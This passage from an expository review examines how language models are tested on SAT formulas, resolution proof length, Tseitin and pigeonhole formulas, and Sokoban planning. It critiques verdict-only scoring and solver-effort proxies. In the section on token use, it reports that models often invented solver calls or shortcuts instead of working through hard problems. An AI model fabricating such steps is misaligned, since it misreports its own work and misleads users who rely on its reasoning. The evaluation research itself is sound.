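| Flips a fair coin for each formula | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 on average |
| Right on all SAT formulas and 60% of UNSAT ones | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The coin scores 0.25 because its two answers are independent, so both are right with probability 0.5 × 0.5. A biased coin does worse, because a coin that answers "satisfiable" with probability p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. A clause counter gives the same answer to both formulas when their clause counts match, so it scores zero on those pairs.

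With 25 variables, GPT-5 had a pair score of 0.79, so by the bounds above, its accuracy was between 79% and 89.5%. Models without reasoning training typically scored below 0.2 on problems with 25 or more variables, which is no better than flipping a coin.

With 50 variables, GPT-5 scored 0.35, but only about 20% of its runs finished within the time limit. The score must cover only those runs, because it could not have been above about 0.20 if the unfinished ones had counted as failures. It is therefore based on at most about 14 pairs, which may have been easier than the rest. The timeouts show that GPT-5 struggled with formulas of this size, but the score is a rough estimate.

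On 2-SAT pairs, GPT-5 kept a high pair score up to 50 variables, while Claude Opus 4 failed nearly all pairs with more than 10. The number of variables alone therefore doesn't explain GPT-5's trouble with 3-SAT, though 3-SAT formulas also have longer clauses.

The pair score can never be higher than the accuracy, so a lower pair score is not in itself a sign of guessing. Zhang, Chen and Chen also tested GPT-5 on edited graph-colouring problems from SATLIB. It had an accuracy of 0.77 and a pair score of 0.60, which they took as evidence that the usual measures overstate reasoning. But the reported figures imply that s was about 0.76 and u about 0.78. If a model with those accuracies made its mistakes independently, its pair score would be 0.76 × 0.78, or about 0.59, so the pair score adds almost no information here beyond s and u. Reporting s and u separately would also expose a model that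 always answers "satisfiable".

Matched pairs don't rule out every shortcut either. NeuroUNSAT, the network described earlier that memorised three small contradictions, classified every formula correctly even though the formulas came in pairs that differed by only one literal.

### The same problems as networks and packing puzzles

A model that decides satisfiability by working through the constraints should also succeed when the same constraints appear in another form. Zhang, Chen and Chen translated their pairs into two other problems, vertex cover and a packing problem. Each translated problem has a solution exactly when the original formula is satisfiable. In vertex cover, the task is to choose at most k nodes of a network so that every connection touches at least one of them. In the packing problem, it is to place objects in a three-dimensional space under certain rules.

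Across all models, the verdict on the formula matched the verdict on the network 75.3% of the time and the verdict on the packing problem 80.2% of the time. Zhang, Chen and Chen take this as a sign of stable decision rules. But a model that answers "yes" to everything would give matching verdicts 100% of the time, and most of the models were near chance on vertex cover.

The disagreements are more informative, because exactly one of the two answers must be right. For vertex cover, the formula answer was right in 73% of disagreements, so accuracy was about 11 points higher on formulas than on networks. For packing, it was right in 53%, so accuracy was only about one point higher. GPT-5's pair score at 25 variables fell from 0.79 on formulas to about 0.27 on networks, possibly in part because the networks are larger. The textbook translation turns a formula with 25 variables and 100 clauses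 into a network with 350 nodes and 625 connections. The drop shows that GPT-5 did not reliably turn the network back into a formula and solve that, but it does not show that GPT-5 guessed on the formulas.

### Checking the assignment

A lucky verdict helps a model much less if the model must also give a satisfying assignment. Es-sebbani and colleagues compared verdicts with assignments on their free-variable family, the 2-SAT formulas described earlier in which each variable is either free or tied to a free one. Llama 3.3 70B correctly called all the 10-clause formulas satisfiable but gave a valid assignment for only one prompt out of 60 (1.7%).

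That is no better than chance. Each dependent variable takes two clauses, so a 10-clause formula has five. A random assignment gets each one right half the time, so it gets all five right about 3% of the time (1 in 32). Llama's perfect verdicts also mean little, because it answered "satisfiable" on 88.3% of the UNSAT formulas in another family.

By the same reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B must have worked out the assignments they got right on the 50-clause formulas, where both scored 8.3%. Those formulas have 25 dependent variables, so a random assignment would succeed about once in 34 million attempts.

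Finding a valid assignment doesn't always require search or even deduction. In the planted-backbone family, each backbone variable appears with only one sign, either always negated or never negated. In the clauses without a backbone variable, all variables have the same sign. Every clause therefore contains a literal whose variable never appears with the opposite sign, so a system can satisfy the whole formula by setting each variable to match its more common sign.

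In a third family, one group of clauses contains only literals without "not" and another contains only literals with it. A single "bridge" clause connects them, such as "not p, or q", where p comes from the first group and q from the second. Setting each variable to match its more common sign usually satisfies every clause except the bridge. In the free-variable family, every variable appears equally often with each sign, so the signs don't help. The table shows how often two models gave valid assignments for each family.

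| Model | Clauses | Planted backbone | Bridge | Free variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 | 63.3% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 71.7% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 | 96.7% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50 | 98.3% | 83.3% | 8.3% |

Llama's results are what one would expect from a model that mostly follows signs. Es-sebbani and colleagues suspect something similar, because the bridge formulas were easier when one group of clauses was much larger than the other. But the three families also differ in how much their variables depend on one another, which could produce the same order. A builder could separate the two explanations by adding clauses that balance the signs in the backbone formulas without changing their solutions.

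### What can back up an "unsatisfiable" answer?

Nobody knows of a witness that is short for every UNSAT formula, so most tests check only the verdict. Es-sebbani and colleagues' contradiction cycles are an exception in principle. A small one has four clauses:

- not a, or b
- not b, or not a
- a, or c
- not c, or a

If a is true, the first clause makes b true and the second then makes a false. If a is false, the third clause makes c true and the fourth then makes a true. Both values lead to a contradiction, so the four clauses can't all be satisfied. Longer chains of variables make longer cycles, so deciding these formulas takes more steps but still requires no search.

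Phi-4-reasoning, a small open reasoning model, was right on 83.3% of the cycles with 5 clauses, 41.7% of those with 20 and none of those with 100. Over all seven sizes, it answered "unsatisfiable" 39% of the time and "satisfiable" 33% of the time. The remaining responses, about 27%, had no usable verdict, so not all of its failures were wrong verdicts. Its limit was 16,384 tokens, half that of most of the other models, and cut-off answers counted as wrong. GPT-OSS-120B never reached its token limit, yet its accuracy fell from 91.7% at 5 clauses to 40.0% at 100. All of its errors were false claims that a solution existed.

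The chain would be a short, checkable proof, but the prompt required only a verdict. A test builder could ask for the chain, and could also reverse one literal to break the cycle and get a satisfiable partner. Every cycle formula in the published test is unsatisfiable, so a model that always answered "unsatisfiable" would get full marks on that family.

For 3-SAT and other general formulas, a test can ask for a small set of clauses that contradict one another. The final version of *SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked for a contradictory set that becomes satisfiable if any clause is removed, and used a solver to check it. DeepSeek R1 gave the right verdict on 87% of the UNSAT formulas in mathematical notation but produced such a set for only 6%. For o3-mini, the figures were 66% and 14%. The task is hard to pass by luck, but it is stricter than necessary, because a set with one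 extra clause is marked wrong even though it still contains a contradiction. Even a correct set isn't a proof, since the solver has to confirm the contradiction.

Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o compare models' explanations with a known set of contradictory conditions. On UNSAT puzzles, R1 gave the right verdict 90.3% of the time and an acceptable explanation 82.1% of the time. This check is looser because GPT-4o looked for a match with that set and did not verify each step.

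If an evaluation checks only the verdict, a model can appear to improve just by changing its default answer. Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, found that Llama 3 70B wrongly claimed solutions for most of a set of UNSAT formulas. They then told it to split the problem into cases, follow the forced consequences, look for contradictions, and claim a solution only after checking a complete assignment. Accuracy rose from 13.3% to 85.0%. With a general request to try again, it was 10.0%. The new prompt may have made the model reason better, or it may only have made it more likely to answer "unsatisfiable". The main comparison used only UNSAT formulas, so it can't distinguish these explanations. With u at 0.85, the pair score could be between 0 and 0.85, depending on how the model did on the SAT partners.

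A system can also label an UNSAT formula correctly just because it searched for a solution and stopped without finding one. WalkSAT, the local search program mentioned earlier, can never prove that a formula is UNSAT. But if it answered "unsatisfiable" after enough failed attempts, it would score close to 1 on small pairs and supply valid assignments for the SAT formulas. A test that combines pairs with checked assignments would correctly show that WalkSAT searches, but not whether it had ruled out every assignment.

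### Changing the order, the names and the length

Reordering a formula's clauses or renaming its variables doesn't change whether it is true. Es-sebbani and colleagues tested whether four of their models were also unaffected by these changes.

Shuffling the clauses changed the results in every family compared. It made the free-variable formulas easier, even though it separated the two clauses that define each dependent variable. The researchers suggest that placing related clauses side by side had led models to settle on a wrong structure too early.

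Another test added filler, meaning extra satisfiable clauses about new variables. For example, the researchers compared a formula of 75 original clauses with the same formula plus 25 filler clauses, and with a formula of 100 original clauses. Filler reduced the share of valid assignments in all three SAT families but had no significant effect on verdicts for the contradiction cycles. This may be partly because an assignment has to satisfy the filler too, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake. In the free-variable family, a small original formula with filler could be easier than a larger one without it, so difficulty doesn't depend only on total length.

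The researchers tested renaming by adding to each 50-clause planted-backbone formula a copy of itself with new names. The combined formulas were about as hard as formulas with 100 different clauses. A system that noticed the repetition could have solved one half and copied the answer, but the models rarely did. Names and settings made little difference by themselves. Accuracy was similar whether fixed sentences described logical statements, party guests, teams or locked doors, but it fell by about 25 points when another language model rewrote each clause as part of a detective, spy or heist story.

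These tests alone can't show whether a system is searching or guessing. The clause counter gives the same answer however the clauses are shuffled or the variables renamed, so it would pass both tests. A solver with a time limit might fail, because the order of the clauses can affect which variable it tries first. If a model's answers change with the order, something other than the logic influences them, but the cause could be either a shortcut or a poor guess during a search. Renaming has a clearer purpose in pigeonhole formulas, which a later section covers.

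### Mathematical notation, machine notation and stories

*SATQuest* changes the presentation more drastically. Its 140 pairs of formulas, made with an adapted version of the NeuroSAT generator, have 3 to 16 variables and four clauses per variable. Each formula appears in mathematical notation, in the numeric format that SAT solvers read, and as two stories about cookies. In the ordinary story, each friend is happy with at least one of several cookies. In the negated story, each friend is unhappy only if every cookie in a disliked combination appears.

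| Model | Measure | Mathematical | Machine | Story | Negated story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Both verdicts right | 63% | 59% | 79% | 68% |
| o3-mini | Valid assignment | 86% | 87% | 90% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Both verdicts right | 78% | 71% | 41% | 58% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Valid assignment | 76% | 67% | 57% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | Both verdicts right | 31% | 34% | 19% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | Valid assignment | 54% | 52% | 36% | 36% |
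| Qwen2.5-7B | Both verdicts right | 10% | 8% | 23% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Valid assignment | 18% | 8% | 6% | 2% |

Zhao and colleagues write that all models did best with mathematical notation, but o3-mini did better on the ordinary stories by both measures. R1's pair score fell by nearly half on those stories, mainly because it recognised only 49% of the UNSAT formulas, down from 87%.

The wording can reverse a model's default answer. In mathematical notation, Qwen2.5-7B was right on 93% of the SAT formulas and 11% of the UNSAT ones, so it called almost everything satisfiable. In the negated stories, it was right on 15% of the SAT formulas and 90% of the UNSAT ones, so it called almost everything unsatisfiable. Its pair score was about 10% both times. A model's bias towards "satisfiable" can therefore depend on the wording, and a test that uses only one wording may miss or misjudge it.

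Some of the failures were clearly misreadings of the formula. In machine notation, the clause "-5 -1" means "not 5, or not 1", but R1 once took it to mean that both variables must be false. A model that makes this mistake may then search competently for a solution to the wrong problem. A builder could check for this by first asking the model to translate each formula into mathematical notation, then scoring the translation separately.

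Training on one format can also lower success on another. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on problems in mathematical notation, rewarding it for finding valid assignments. Its success rate rose from 12.9% to 70.8% on that notation but fell from 4.4% to 0.6% on the ordinary stories. Training on both formats gave 64.4% on the notation and 10.5% on the stories.

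## Is a problem that is hard for a solver also hard for a model?

Rewording a formula changes its appearance but not its logic. A researcher can also keep formulas at nearly the same size and density while changing how much work they take to solve. If a model searches roughly as a solver does, formulas that take the solver more work should be harder for the model too. For UNSAT formulas, theorists measure this work by the length of a proof.

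### Proofs by resolution

Resolution is a proof method with one rule. When one clause contains a variable and another contains its negation, the rule combines their other literals into a new clause. From "a or b" and "not b or c", it produces "a or c", because a must be true if b is false, and c must be true if b is true. A resolution proof that a formula is UNSAT applies this rule until it produces a clause with no literals, which no assignment can satisfy.

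The four-clause contradiction cycle from the previous section has a short proof:

1. "Not a, or b" and "not b, or not a" give "not a".
2. "a, or c" and "not c, or a" give "a".
3. "Not a" and "a" give the empty clause.

This proof has length seven, counting the four original clauses and the three new ones. Every UNSAT formula has a resolution proof, but for some formulas even the shortest proof is enormous.

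Nordström (2015) explains in *On the Interplay Between Proof Complexity and SAT Solving* that every clause a CDCL solver learns follows from earlier clauses by resolution. The record of a run on an UNSAT formula therefore contains a resolution proof. Unless the solver first simplifies the formula by a method stronger than resolution, it can't finish in fewer steps than the shortest resolution proof has.

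Pigeonhole formulas are the best-known hard case. They encode the false claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes without sharing. Each formula has one variable for each combination of pigeon and hole, one clause per pigeon requiring it to be in some hole, and a two-literal clause for each hole and each pair of pigeons, forbidding both pigeons from being in that hole. Four pigeons and three holes make 12 variables and 22 clauses. A person can tell that the formula is UNSAT by counting the pigeons and holes, but resolution cannot count efficiently. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the length of the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with n.

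### Why the shape of a graph matters

Tseitin formulas are parity equations on a graph. Each edge is a variable, and each vertex has a label of 0 or 1 that fixes whether an even or odd number of its edges are true. Adding up the equations for all vertices counts every edge twice, so the total must be even. If the labels add up to an odd number, the formula is UNSAT.

Take a triangle with edges x, y and z, whose vertices have the labels 1, 0 and 0:

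- x + y = 1
- x + z = 0
- y + z = 0

Adding the first and third equations cancels y and leaves x + z = 1, which contradicts the second. Resolution can reproduce this addition. Each equation is written as a pair of clauses, such as "x, or y" and "not x, or not y" for the first. Resolving these with the two clauses of the third equation gives "x, or z" and "not x, or not z", which together mean x + z = 1.

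The number of clauses the imitation needs grows exponentially with the length of the equation. An equation with k variables takes 2^(k−1) clauses, so one with two variables takes two clauses and one with 30 takes over 500 million.

The length of the equations depends on the graph. If we add the vertices' equations one at a time, any edge between two vertices already added cancels, which leaves an equation about the edges from the added vertices to the rest of the graph. On a ladder, made of two rails joined by rungs, we can add the vertices from one end to the other. At most three edges then connect the added vertices to the rest, so no intermediate equation needs more than four clauses, and the length of the proof grows only in proportion to the length of the ladder.

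An expander is a graph in which every set of up to half the vertices has many edges leading out, in proportion to the size of the set. Whatever order we add the vertices in, the equation will contain a large share of the graph's edges by the time we have added half of the vertices, so the number of clauses is exponential in the size of the graph.

That argument covers only one way of writing a proof. Alasdair Urquhart proved in 1987 that every resolution proof for Tseitin formulas on expanders is exponentially long. Ben-Sasson and Wigderson later gave a general reason. If every proof of a formula of size N includes a clause with at least w literals, then every proof is at least about exp(c·w²/N) long, for some constant c. On an expander, w grows in proportion to N, so the exponent does too.

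All of this applies to resolution, but a different method can make the formulas easy on both kinds of graph. Gaussian elimination solves the equations quickly, and anyone who recognises a Tseitin formula on a connected graph only has to add up the labels.

### Conflict counts and proof length

Finding the shortest proof is usually impractical, so researchers tend to use a solver's conflict count instead. *How to Discover Short, Shorter, and the Shortest Proofs of Unsatisfiability* (Sidorov, van der Linden and colleagues, 2026) found that, on small random 3-SAT formulas, the solver CaDiCaL's proof was at least 50% longer than the shortest in a quarter of cases, even after a program had removed the unused steps. The paper also explains that, unless P equals NP, no algorithm can find the shortest proof in time polynomial in that proof's length.

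The gap can be far larger than 50%. Nordström describes formulas that have short resolution proofs but are extremely hard for CDCL solvers in practice, even harder than some formulas that provably need long proofs. Solvers became very fast on these short-proof formulas once researchers replaced the usual rule for choosing variables with a good fixed order. A high conflict count can therefore reflect a poor choice of variables even when a short proof exists. A satisfiable formula has no proof of unsatisfiability, and its conflict count depends partly on how soon the solver happens to find a solution.

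### Nearly equal density, unequal effort

Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, used Tseitin formulas to test whether solver effort predicts what language models get wrong. The hard formulas came from random graphs with three edges at every vertex, which are very likely to be expanders, and the easy ones came from ladders. Every expander formula has a density of 2.67. The ladders' density is slightly lower because their four corner vertices have only two edges. The table shows the number of conflicts the solver Glucose encountered.

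| Variables (approximate) | Expander, median conflicts | Ladder, median conflicts | Ratio of mean conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28.5 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 18 | 68.5 | 20 | 3.5 |
| 24 | 113 | 33 | 3.6 |
| 36 | 550 | 59 | 10.2 |
| 48 | 2,551 | 84 | 28.5 |
| 60 | 5,550 | 117 | 51.4 |

The larger expander formulas were also harder for five other solvers. At about 60 variables, their ratios ranged from 32 to 227, so the size of the gap depends on the solver.

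Verma then gave the same 243 formulas to Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. The set had 60 expander formulas, 60 ladder formulas, 3 pigeonhole formulas and 120 random formulas. Half of the random formulas were satisfiable, with a density of about 3, and half were unsatisfiable, with a density of about 6. The models read the formulas in the numeric format that SAT solvers use and had to reply with only a verdict. Verma counted a missing verdict as wrong.

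| Formulas | Correct verdict | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, density 3 | SAT | 92% | 100% | 38% |
| Expander | UNSAT | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Ladder | UNSAT | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Random, density 6 | UNSAT | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Pigeonhole (three formulas) | UNSAT | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Ladder minus expander | | +20 points | −32 points | +17 points |

If solver effort predicted accuracy, all three models should have done better on ladders. Llama 3.3 did (p = 0.015), and Mistral Large 3 also did better, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.06). Llama 4 did much worse on them (p < 0.001). Across all three models, accuracy was only 1.7 points higher on ladders (p = 0.74).

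The other families didn't fit the prediction any better. Among the UNSAT formulas, the random ones were the easiest for Glucose, yet every model did worst or nearly worst on them. Across all UNSAT formulas, the models were slightly more likely to be right when Glucose had more conflicts (a correlation of 0.15). Density didn't predict accuracy consistently either.

The formulas were small, which limits what this result can show. They had 12 to 30 variables, and the expander formulas seem to have had no more than 24. At those sizes, Glucose needed only about 3.5 times as many conflicts on expanders as on ladders. The 51-fold difference appears at about 60 variables, which the accuracy test did not include. Verma chose smaller formulas because accuracy on larger ones approaches its floor.

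### Renaming the pigeons

Two of the models got all three pigeonhole formulas right, even though proofs for this family grow exponentially. Small pigeonhole formulas aren't especially hard for Glucose, which ran into 7 conflicts on the formula with 12 variables and 30 on the one with 20, about as many as on ladders of similar size. Pigeonhole formulas are also famous, and the usual way of writing them has an obvious pattern. With three holes, the first pigeon's variables are 1, 2 and 3, the second's are 4, 5 and 6, and so on. A model might recognise this pattern and answer from memory.

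To test how much the models depended on appearance, Verma took five pigeonhole formulas with three to seven holes and made 15 disguised versions of each by renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses and literals. These changes don't affect the length of the shortest resolution proof, because every step of a proof for the original still works after renaming. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7%. Llama 4's rose from zero to 6.7%, and only its results on the three-hole formulas changed. Llama 4's accuracy could not have fallen, because it had got every original wrong, so its stable score is not evidence that it ignored appearance.

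Verma also tried satisfiable formulas that resemble pigeonhole formulas. Llama 3.3 wrongly called 18.8% of these unsatisfiable, compared with 2.1% of random satisfiable formulas of the same size and density. The resemblance raised the error rate, but if the model had answered "unsatisfiable" whenever the pattern appeared, it would have got nearly all the lookalikes wrong. Perhaps it recognised the pigeons and holes and then compared their numbers. That would be a sound method for this family, but it would work only when the model could recognise the family.

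### Does puzzle size explain the other results?

Two other studies seem to show that structure or solver effort does affect model performance. *Beyond Clause Count* (Jiang and Cai, 2026) also used Tseitin formulas and found that families with the same number of clauses but different graph structures could differ substantially in difficulty for language models. It also found that overall accuracy often hid a strong bias towards one verdict.

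Formulas with the same number of clauses can still differ in many ways. A vertex with three edges needs four clauses of three literals, while a vertex with four edges needs eight clauses of four literals. A formula with 64 clauses could have 16 vertices, 24 variables and 192 literals, or 8 vertices, 16 variables and 256 literals. Verma points out that Jiang and Cai's families differed in number of variables, input length and clause width. Jiang and Cai's result shows that the number of clauses is a poor measure of difficulty, but it can't establish that proof length is the cause.

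Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) reported a clearer trend in *ZebraLogic*, a set of 1,000 puzzles about people in a row of houses. Each person has a different name, drink, hobby and so on, and the clues, such as "the tea drinker lives in house 3", allow exactly one arrangement. They ran the solver Z3 on each puzzle 32 times and averaged the number of conflicts. The models' accuracy fell as conflicts rose, and most models struggled above 20.

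Accuracy also fell as the number of possible arrangements grew. That number is (N!)^M for N houses and M attributes, so three houses with four attributes allow 1,296 arrangements, and six houses with six attributes allow about 10¹⁷.

| Model | Under 10³ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
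| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

The number of conflicts Z3 encounters also varies with grid size, so a plot of accuracy against conflicts partly compares small puzzles with large ones. Size alone could produce a steep fall in accuracy, because a puzzle counts as solved only if every cell is right. A model that fills each cell correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, would solve 81% of puzzles with four cells but only 16% of those with 36.

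Lin and colleagues plotted accuracy against conflicts and against the number of arrangements separately, so their plots don't show whether conflicts predict anything about accuracy that size doesn't. A fairer comparison would be between puzzles of the same size with few and many conflicts, which is possible because the set contains 40 puzzles of each size.

Zhao and colleagues' SATQuest results have the same weakness. Models were generally less accurate on formulas that required a solver to make more choices, but the formulas also varied in size, which may explain some of the difference.

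### Do models write more when a solver works harder?

Accuracy is a coarse measure because it doesn't show whether a model did more work on a harder problem. Several groups have therefore compared solver effort with the number of tokens a model produces.

Lin and colleagues found that o1-preview used about 400 hidden reasoning tokens per Z3 conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, but its token use levelled off above 30 conflicts. Token use also rose with the number of possible arrangements, so puzzle size may again partly explain the pattern.

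Models don't always write more when problems are harder. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, responses generally got longer on problems where solvers made more choices. But o3-mini's responses got shorter on the most complex formulas when it had to find a minimal set of clauses that caused a contradiction, or a minimal set to remove to resolve it. The researchers found that models often invented solver calls or shortcuts on such problems instead of working through them.

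Verma compared tokens on expander and ladder formulas, where size varies much less. Llama 3.3 used a median of 555 tokens on expanders and 557 on ladders. Llama 4 used about 1,223 on expanders and 1,387 on ladders, and Mistral Large 3 showed no significant difference.

Verma also tested a reasoning model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. It used a median of 8,385 tokens on expanders and 9,998 on ladders, even though expanders take solvers more effort. These medians leave out runs that gave no verdict or used at least 95% of the limit. Dropping the longest runs can hide extra work, but it probably doesn't explain why ladders took more tokens, since it removed 12 ladder runs and only 7 expander runs.

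Most of the runs that hit the token limit were on random UNSAT formulas. Nemotron gave a verdict on 28 of these formulas, used up its tokens on all 28, and was right once. Yet Glucose solved 24-variable formulas of this kind with a median of only 11 conflicts.

One possible reason is that a conflict count doesn't include the work of reading the formula. A random formula with 24 variables and a density of 6 has 144 clauses, while an expander formula with as many variables has 64. A solver can find the next forced value almost instantly, so a contradiction that follows from a long series of forced values takes it very little work. A language model has to find each of those values in the text and may miss one.

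A second experiment, with larger formulas and a 32,768-token limit, came closer to the prediction. Nemotron used a median of 19,976 tokens on expanders and 17,889 on ladders. With only 24 usable runs of each kind, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.17), so this experiment neither establishes a link with solver effort nor rules out a moderate one.

More recent models seem to write more when a solver works harder, at least on puzzles. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *SMTrap* that the output of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on Sudoku and house puzzles generally got longer as Z3's conflict count rose. Grid size can't explain the Sudoku result, because a standard Sudoku grid always has 81 cells. The disagreement with Verma's results could be because these puzzles have solutions, whereas Verma's Tseitin formulas have none, or because these models are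 stronger than the ones Verma tested.

### What a missing gap can mean

Verma's results are good evidence against assuming that a solver's conflict count will rank test items by difficulty for any language model. They are much weaker evidence about models that search, because the three models in the accuracy test showed few signs of searching.

Llama 4 labeled essentially all the random formulas satisfiable, whether they were or not. Llama 3.3 labeled most of the unsatisfiable Tseitin formulas satisfiable, the same bias that the older Llama 3 70B showed in Sourav and Balwani's study.

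If a model guesses, its accuracy doesn't show which formulas are harder to search. Suppose it answers "unsatisfiable" 30% of the time, whatever the formula. Its expected accuracy is then 30% on both expanders and ladders, even if one kind takes a thousand times as much search as the other. With 60 formulas of each kind, its two measured accuracies would differ by chance, but by no more than about 16 points 95% of the time.

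Llama 4's gap of −32 points is too large for that explanation, so something about the formulas must have affected its verdicts. The cause might have been the short clauses at the ladder's corners, or a regular order in how its edges were numbered. Verma renamed and shuffled only the pigeonhole formulas, so the published results can't show whether the gap would remain if these formulas were renamed and shuffled too.

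A capable model might also show no gap. If it has enough tokens to solve every formula, its accuracy will be close to 100% on both kinds. If it recognises the parity equations, the lower bounds for resolution no longer apply to its method. A test of solver-like search therefore needs formulas that a model solves often enough to rule out guessing but not so reliably that every score is perfect.

Asking models for proofs would help rule out guessing. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had models write proofs that a program could check. On a proof-writing task that includes Tseitin problems, o3 succeeded 22% of the time and o4-mini 6%. The proofs use natural deduction, a more powerful system than resolution, so a formula that needs a very long resolution proof may have a much shorter natural deduction proof.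 A model could score low because it had trouble finding the parity argument or because it made mistakes in writing it out.

Tseitin formulas also allow a simpler check. On a connected graph, changing the label of one vertex turns an UNSAT formula into one with solutions, because the labels then add up to an even number. An expander formula with 16 vertices and 24 variables would have 512 solutions, and a random assignment would have a 1 in 32,768 chance of being one of them. A model that finds these solutions and also recognises the UNSAT versions is not guessing. If it then does much worse on large expanders than on ladders of the same size, it is probably working clause by clause, as a solver does. A model that solves the equations directly should show a much smaller gap between the two.

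## What do Sokoban and other planning puzzles add?

The solution to a planning puzzle is a sequence of moves, and each move starts from the position that the earlier moves produced. The sequence can be far longer than the description of the puzzle, and some mistakes can't be undone. By contrast, a satisfying assignment for a formula with 100 variables is a list of 100 values that a solver can choose in any order.

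In Sokoban, a player moves around a grid with walls and has to push every box onto a target. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull. In Rush Hour, cars and trucks crowd a small grid, and each can slide only along its own row or column. The aim is to get one particular car out.

### What PSPACE-hardness means for a puzzle

Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is both PSPACE-hard and in PSPACE. Gary Flake and Eric Baum proved the same for Rush Hour in 2002. Culberson's proof shows how to build boards on which the pushes simulate, step by step, a computer with a small memory. With only 50 bits of memory, such a computer can count up to 2⁵⁰, about a quadrillion. A board that simulates this count takes at least one move per step, so its shortest solution is at least about a quadrillion moves long, even though the board is only moderately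 large.

That result concerns boards of growing size. On a given board, the shortest solution never repeats a position, so it can't have more moves than the board has positions. With s open squares and b boxes, there are at most C(s, b) × (s − b) positions, where C(s, b) counts the ways to place the boxes and s − b is the number of squares left for the player.

| Open squares | Boxes | Positions (at most) |
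|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 240 |
| 100 | 4 | 376 million |
| 80 | 20 | 2 × 10²⁰ |

An ordinary computer can go through every position in the first two rows. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on training language models to act over several turns, includes a board with eight open squares and one box. The board has at most 56 positions, and the player solves it by pushing the box down twice. Sokoban's PSPACE-hardness has no bearing on how hard such a board is.

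### How one push can ruin a board

On the board below, # is a wall, P the player, X a box and O the target.

```
########
#      #
#  X   #
#  P O #
########
```

The player can solve it in seven moves: left, up, right, right, up, right, down. The two consecutive moves to the right push the box until it is above the target, and the last move pushes it down.

Suppose the player starts by moving up instead. The box is now against the top wall, and the player would have to stand inside that wall to push it down. The box can still slide left and right along the top row, but the target is in the bottom row, so the puzzle can no longer be solved. In *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026), the instructions for models include a warning not to push boxes into corners or against walls "where they can't be moved again". Here the box can still move, so a model that took the warning literally could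 miss the danger.

With one box, a search soon runs out of things to try after the bad push. On a larger board with 40 open squares and five boxes, one of them stuck, the player and the other four boxes can be arranged in up to 2.9 million ways for each square the stuck box can reach, and none of these positions leads to a solution. A search that doesn't recognise the dead end may explore them all before it goes back to the bad push. DPLL can also waste a lot of time in a wrong branch, but each of its branches ends after at most as many choices as there are variables.

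Rush Hour has no dead ends, because a vehicle can always slide back to where it was. It is hard because it requires long detours, in which the player must move many vehicles out of the way and often back again. Testing a model on both Sokoban and Rush Hour could therefore help show whether it struggles with irreversible mistakes or with long plans.

### Learned guidance on human-made boards

*Left Heavy Tails and the Effectiveness of the Policy and Value Networks* (Feng, Gomes and Selman, 2022) studies 10,871 Sokoban boards that people designed over several decades. The boards had about 20 boxes on average, compared with four in some earlier work on neural networks. Sokolution, a specialised solver, solved 8,272 of them within ten minutes each. The researchers picked 200 of the unsolved boards at random and gave Sokolution two hours on each. The 137 it still failed to solve became the hard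 set.

They then trained a neural network on Sokolution's solutions. One part of the network, the policy, gives a probability to each of the four possible moves. The other part, the value estimate, predicts how many moves remain. The network guides a best-first search, which keeps a list of positions it has reached but not yet explored and always continues from the one with the lowest score:

score = (moves so far + estimated moves remaining) / policy's probability for the last move

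Suppose the policy gives a probability of 0.8 to moving right and 0.1 to pushing up, and the estimated total is 40 moves either way. The scores are 50 and 400, so the search tries moving right first. It comes back to the push only when every other position on its list scores above 400. If the policy keeps giving about 0.8 to the moves it prefers, that happens once their estimated totals exceed 320 moves. A bad probability can therefore delay the correct move for a long time, but it doesn't rule the move out.

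This search solved 69% of the hard set within ten minutes per board. Comparing the two methods on this set favors the guided search, because the set contains only boards that Sokolution had failed to solve. On the training boards, all of which Sokolution had solved, the guided search solved 93%, so each method solved boards that the other missed. Still, the network helped solve many boards that Sokolution could not, even though it had learned only from boards that Sokolution could solve.

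To find out what the network contributed, Feng and colleagues ran the search with different kinds of guidance on test boards that Sokolution had solved but the network had not trained on. An expansion means listing the positions that are one move away from a given position.

| Guidance | Solved within 1,000 expansions | Solved within 32,000 expansions |
|---|---|---|
| None (breadth-first search) | 0.32% | 11.2% |
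| Value estimate alone | 4.17% | 19.6% |
| Policy alone | 28.2% | 44.6% |
| Policy, value estimate and moves so far | 32.4% | 50.0% |

The policy alone solved more boards with 1,000 expansions than any method without a policy solved with 32,000. Most boards in the study have solutions of hundreds or thousands of moves, so a search with 1,000 expansions can explore few wrong moves. On the boards solved within that limit, the policy must have picked most of the moves correctly. Raising the limit to 32,000 increased the share of boards solved by another 16 percentage points, because the search could recover from more of the policy's mistakes.

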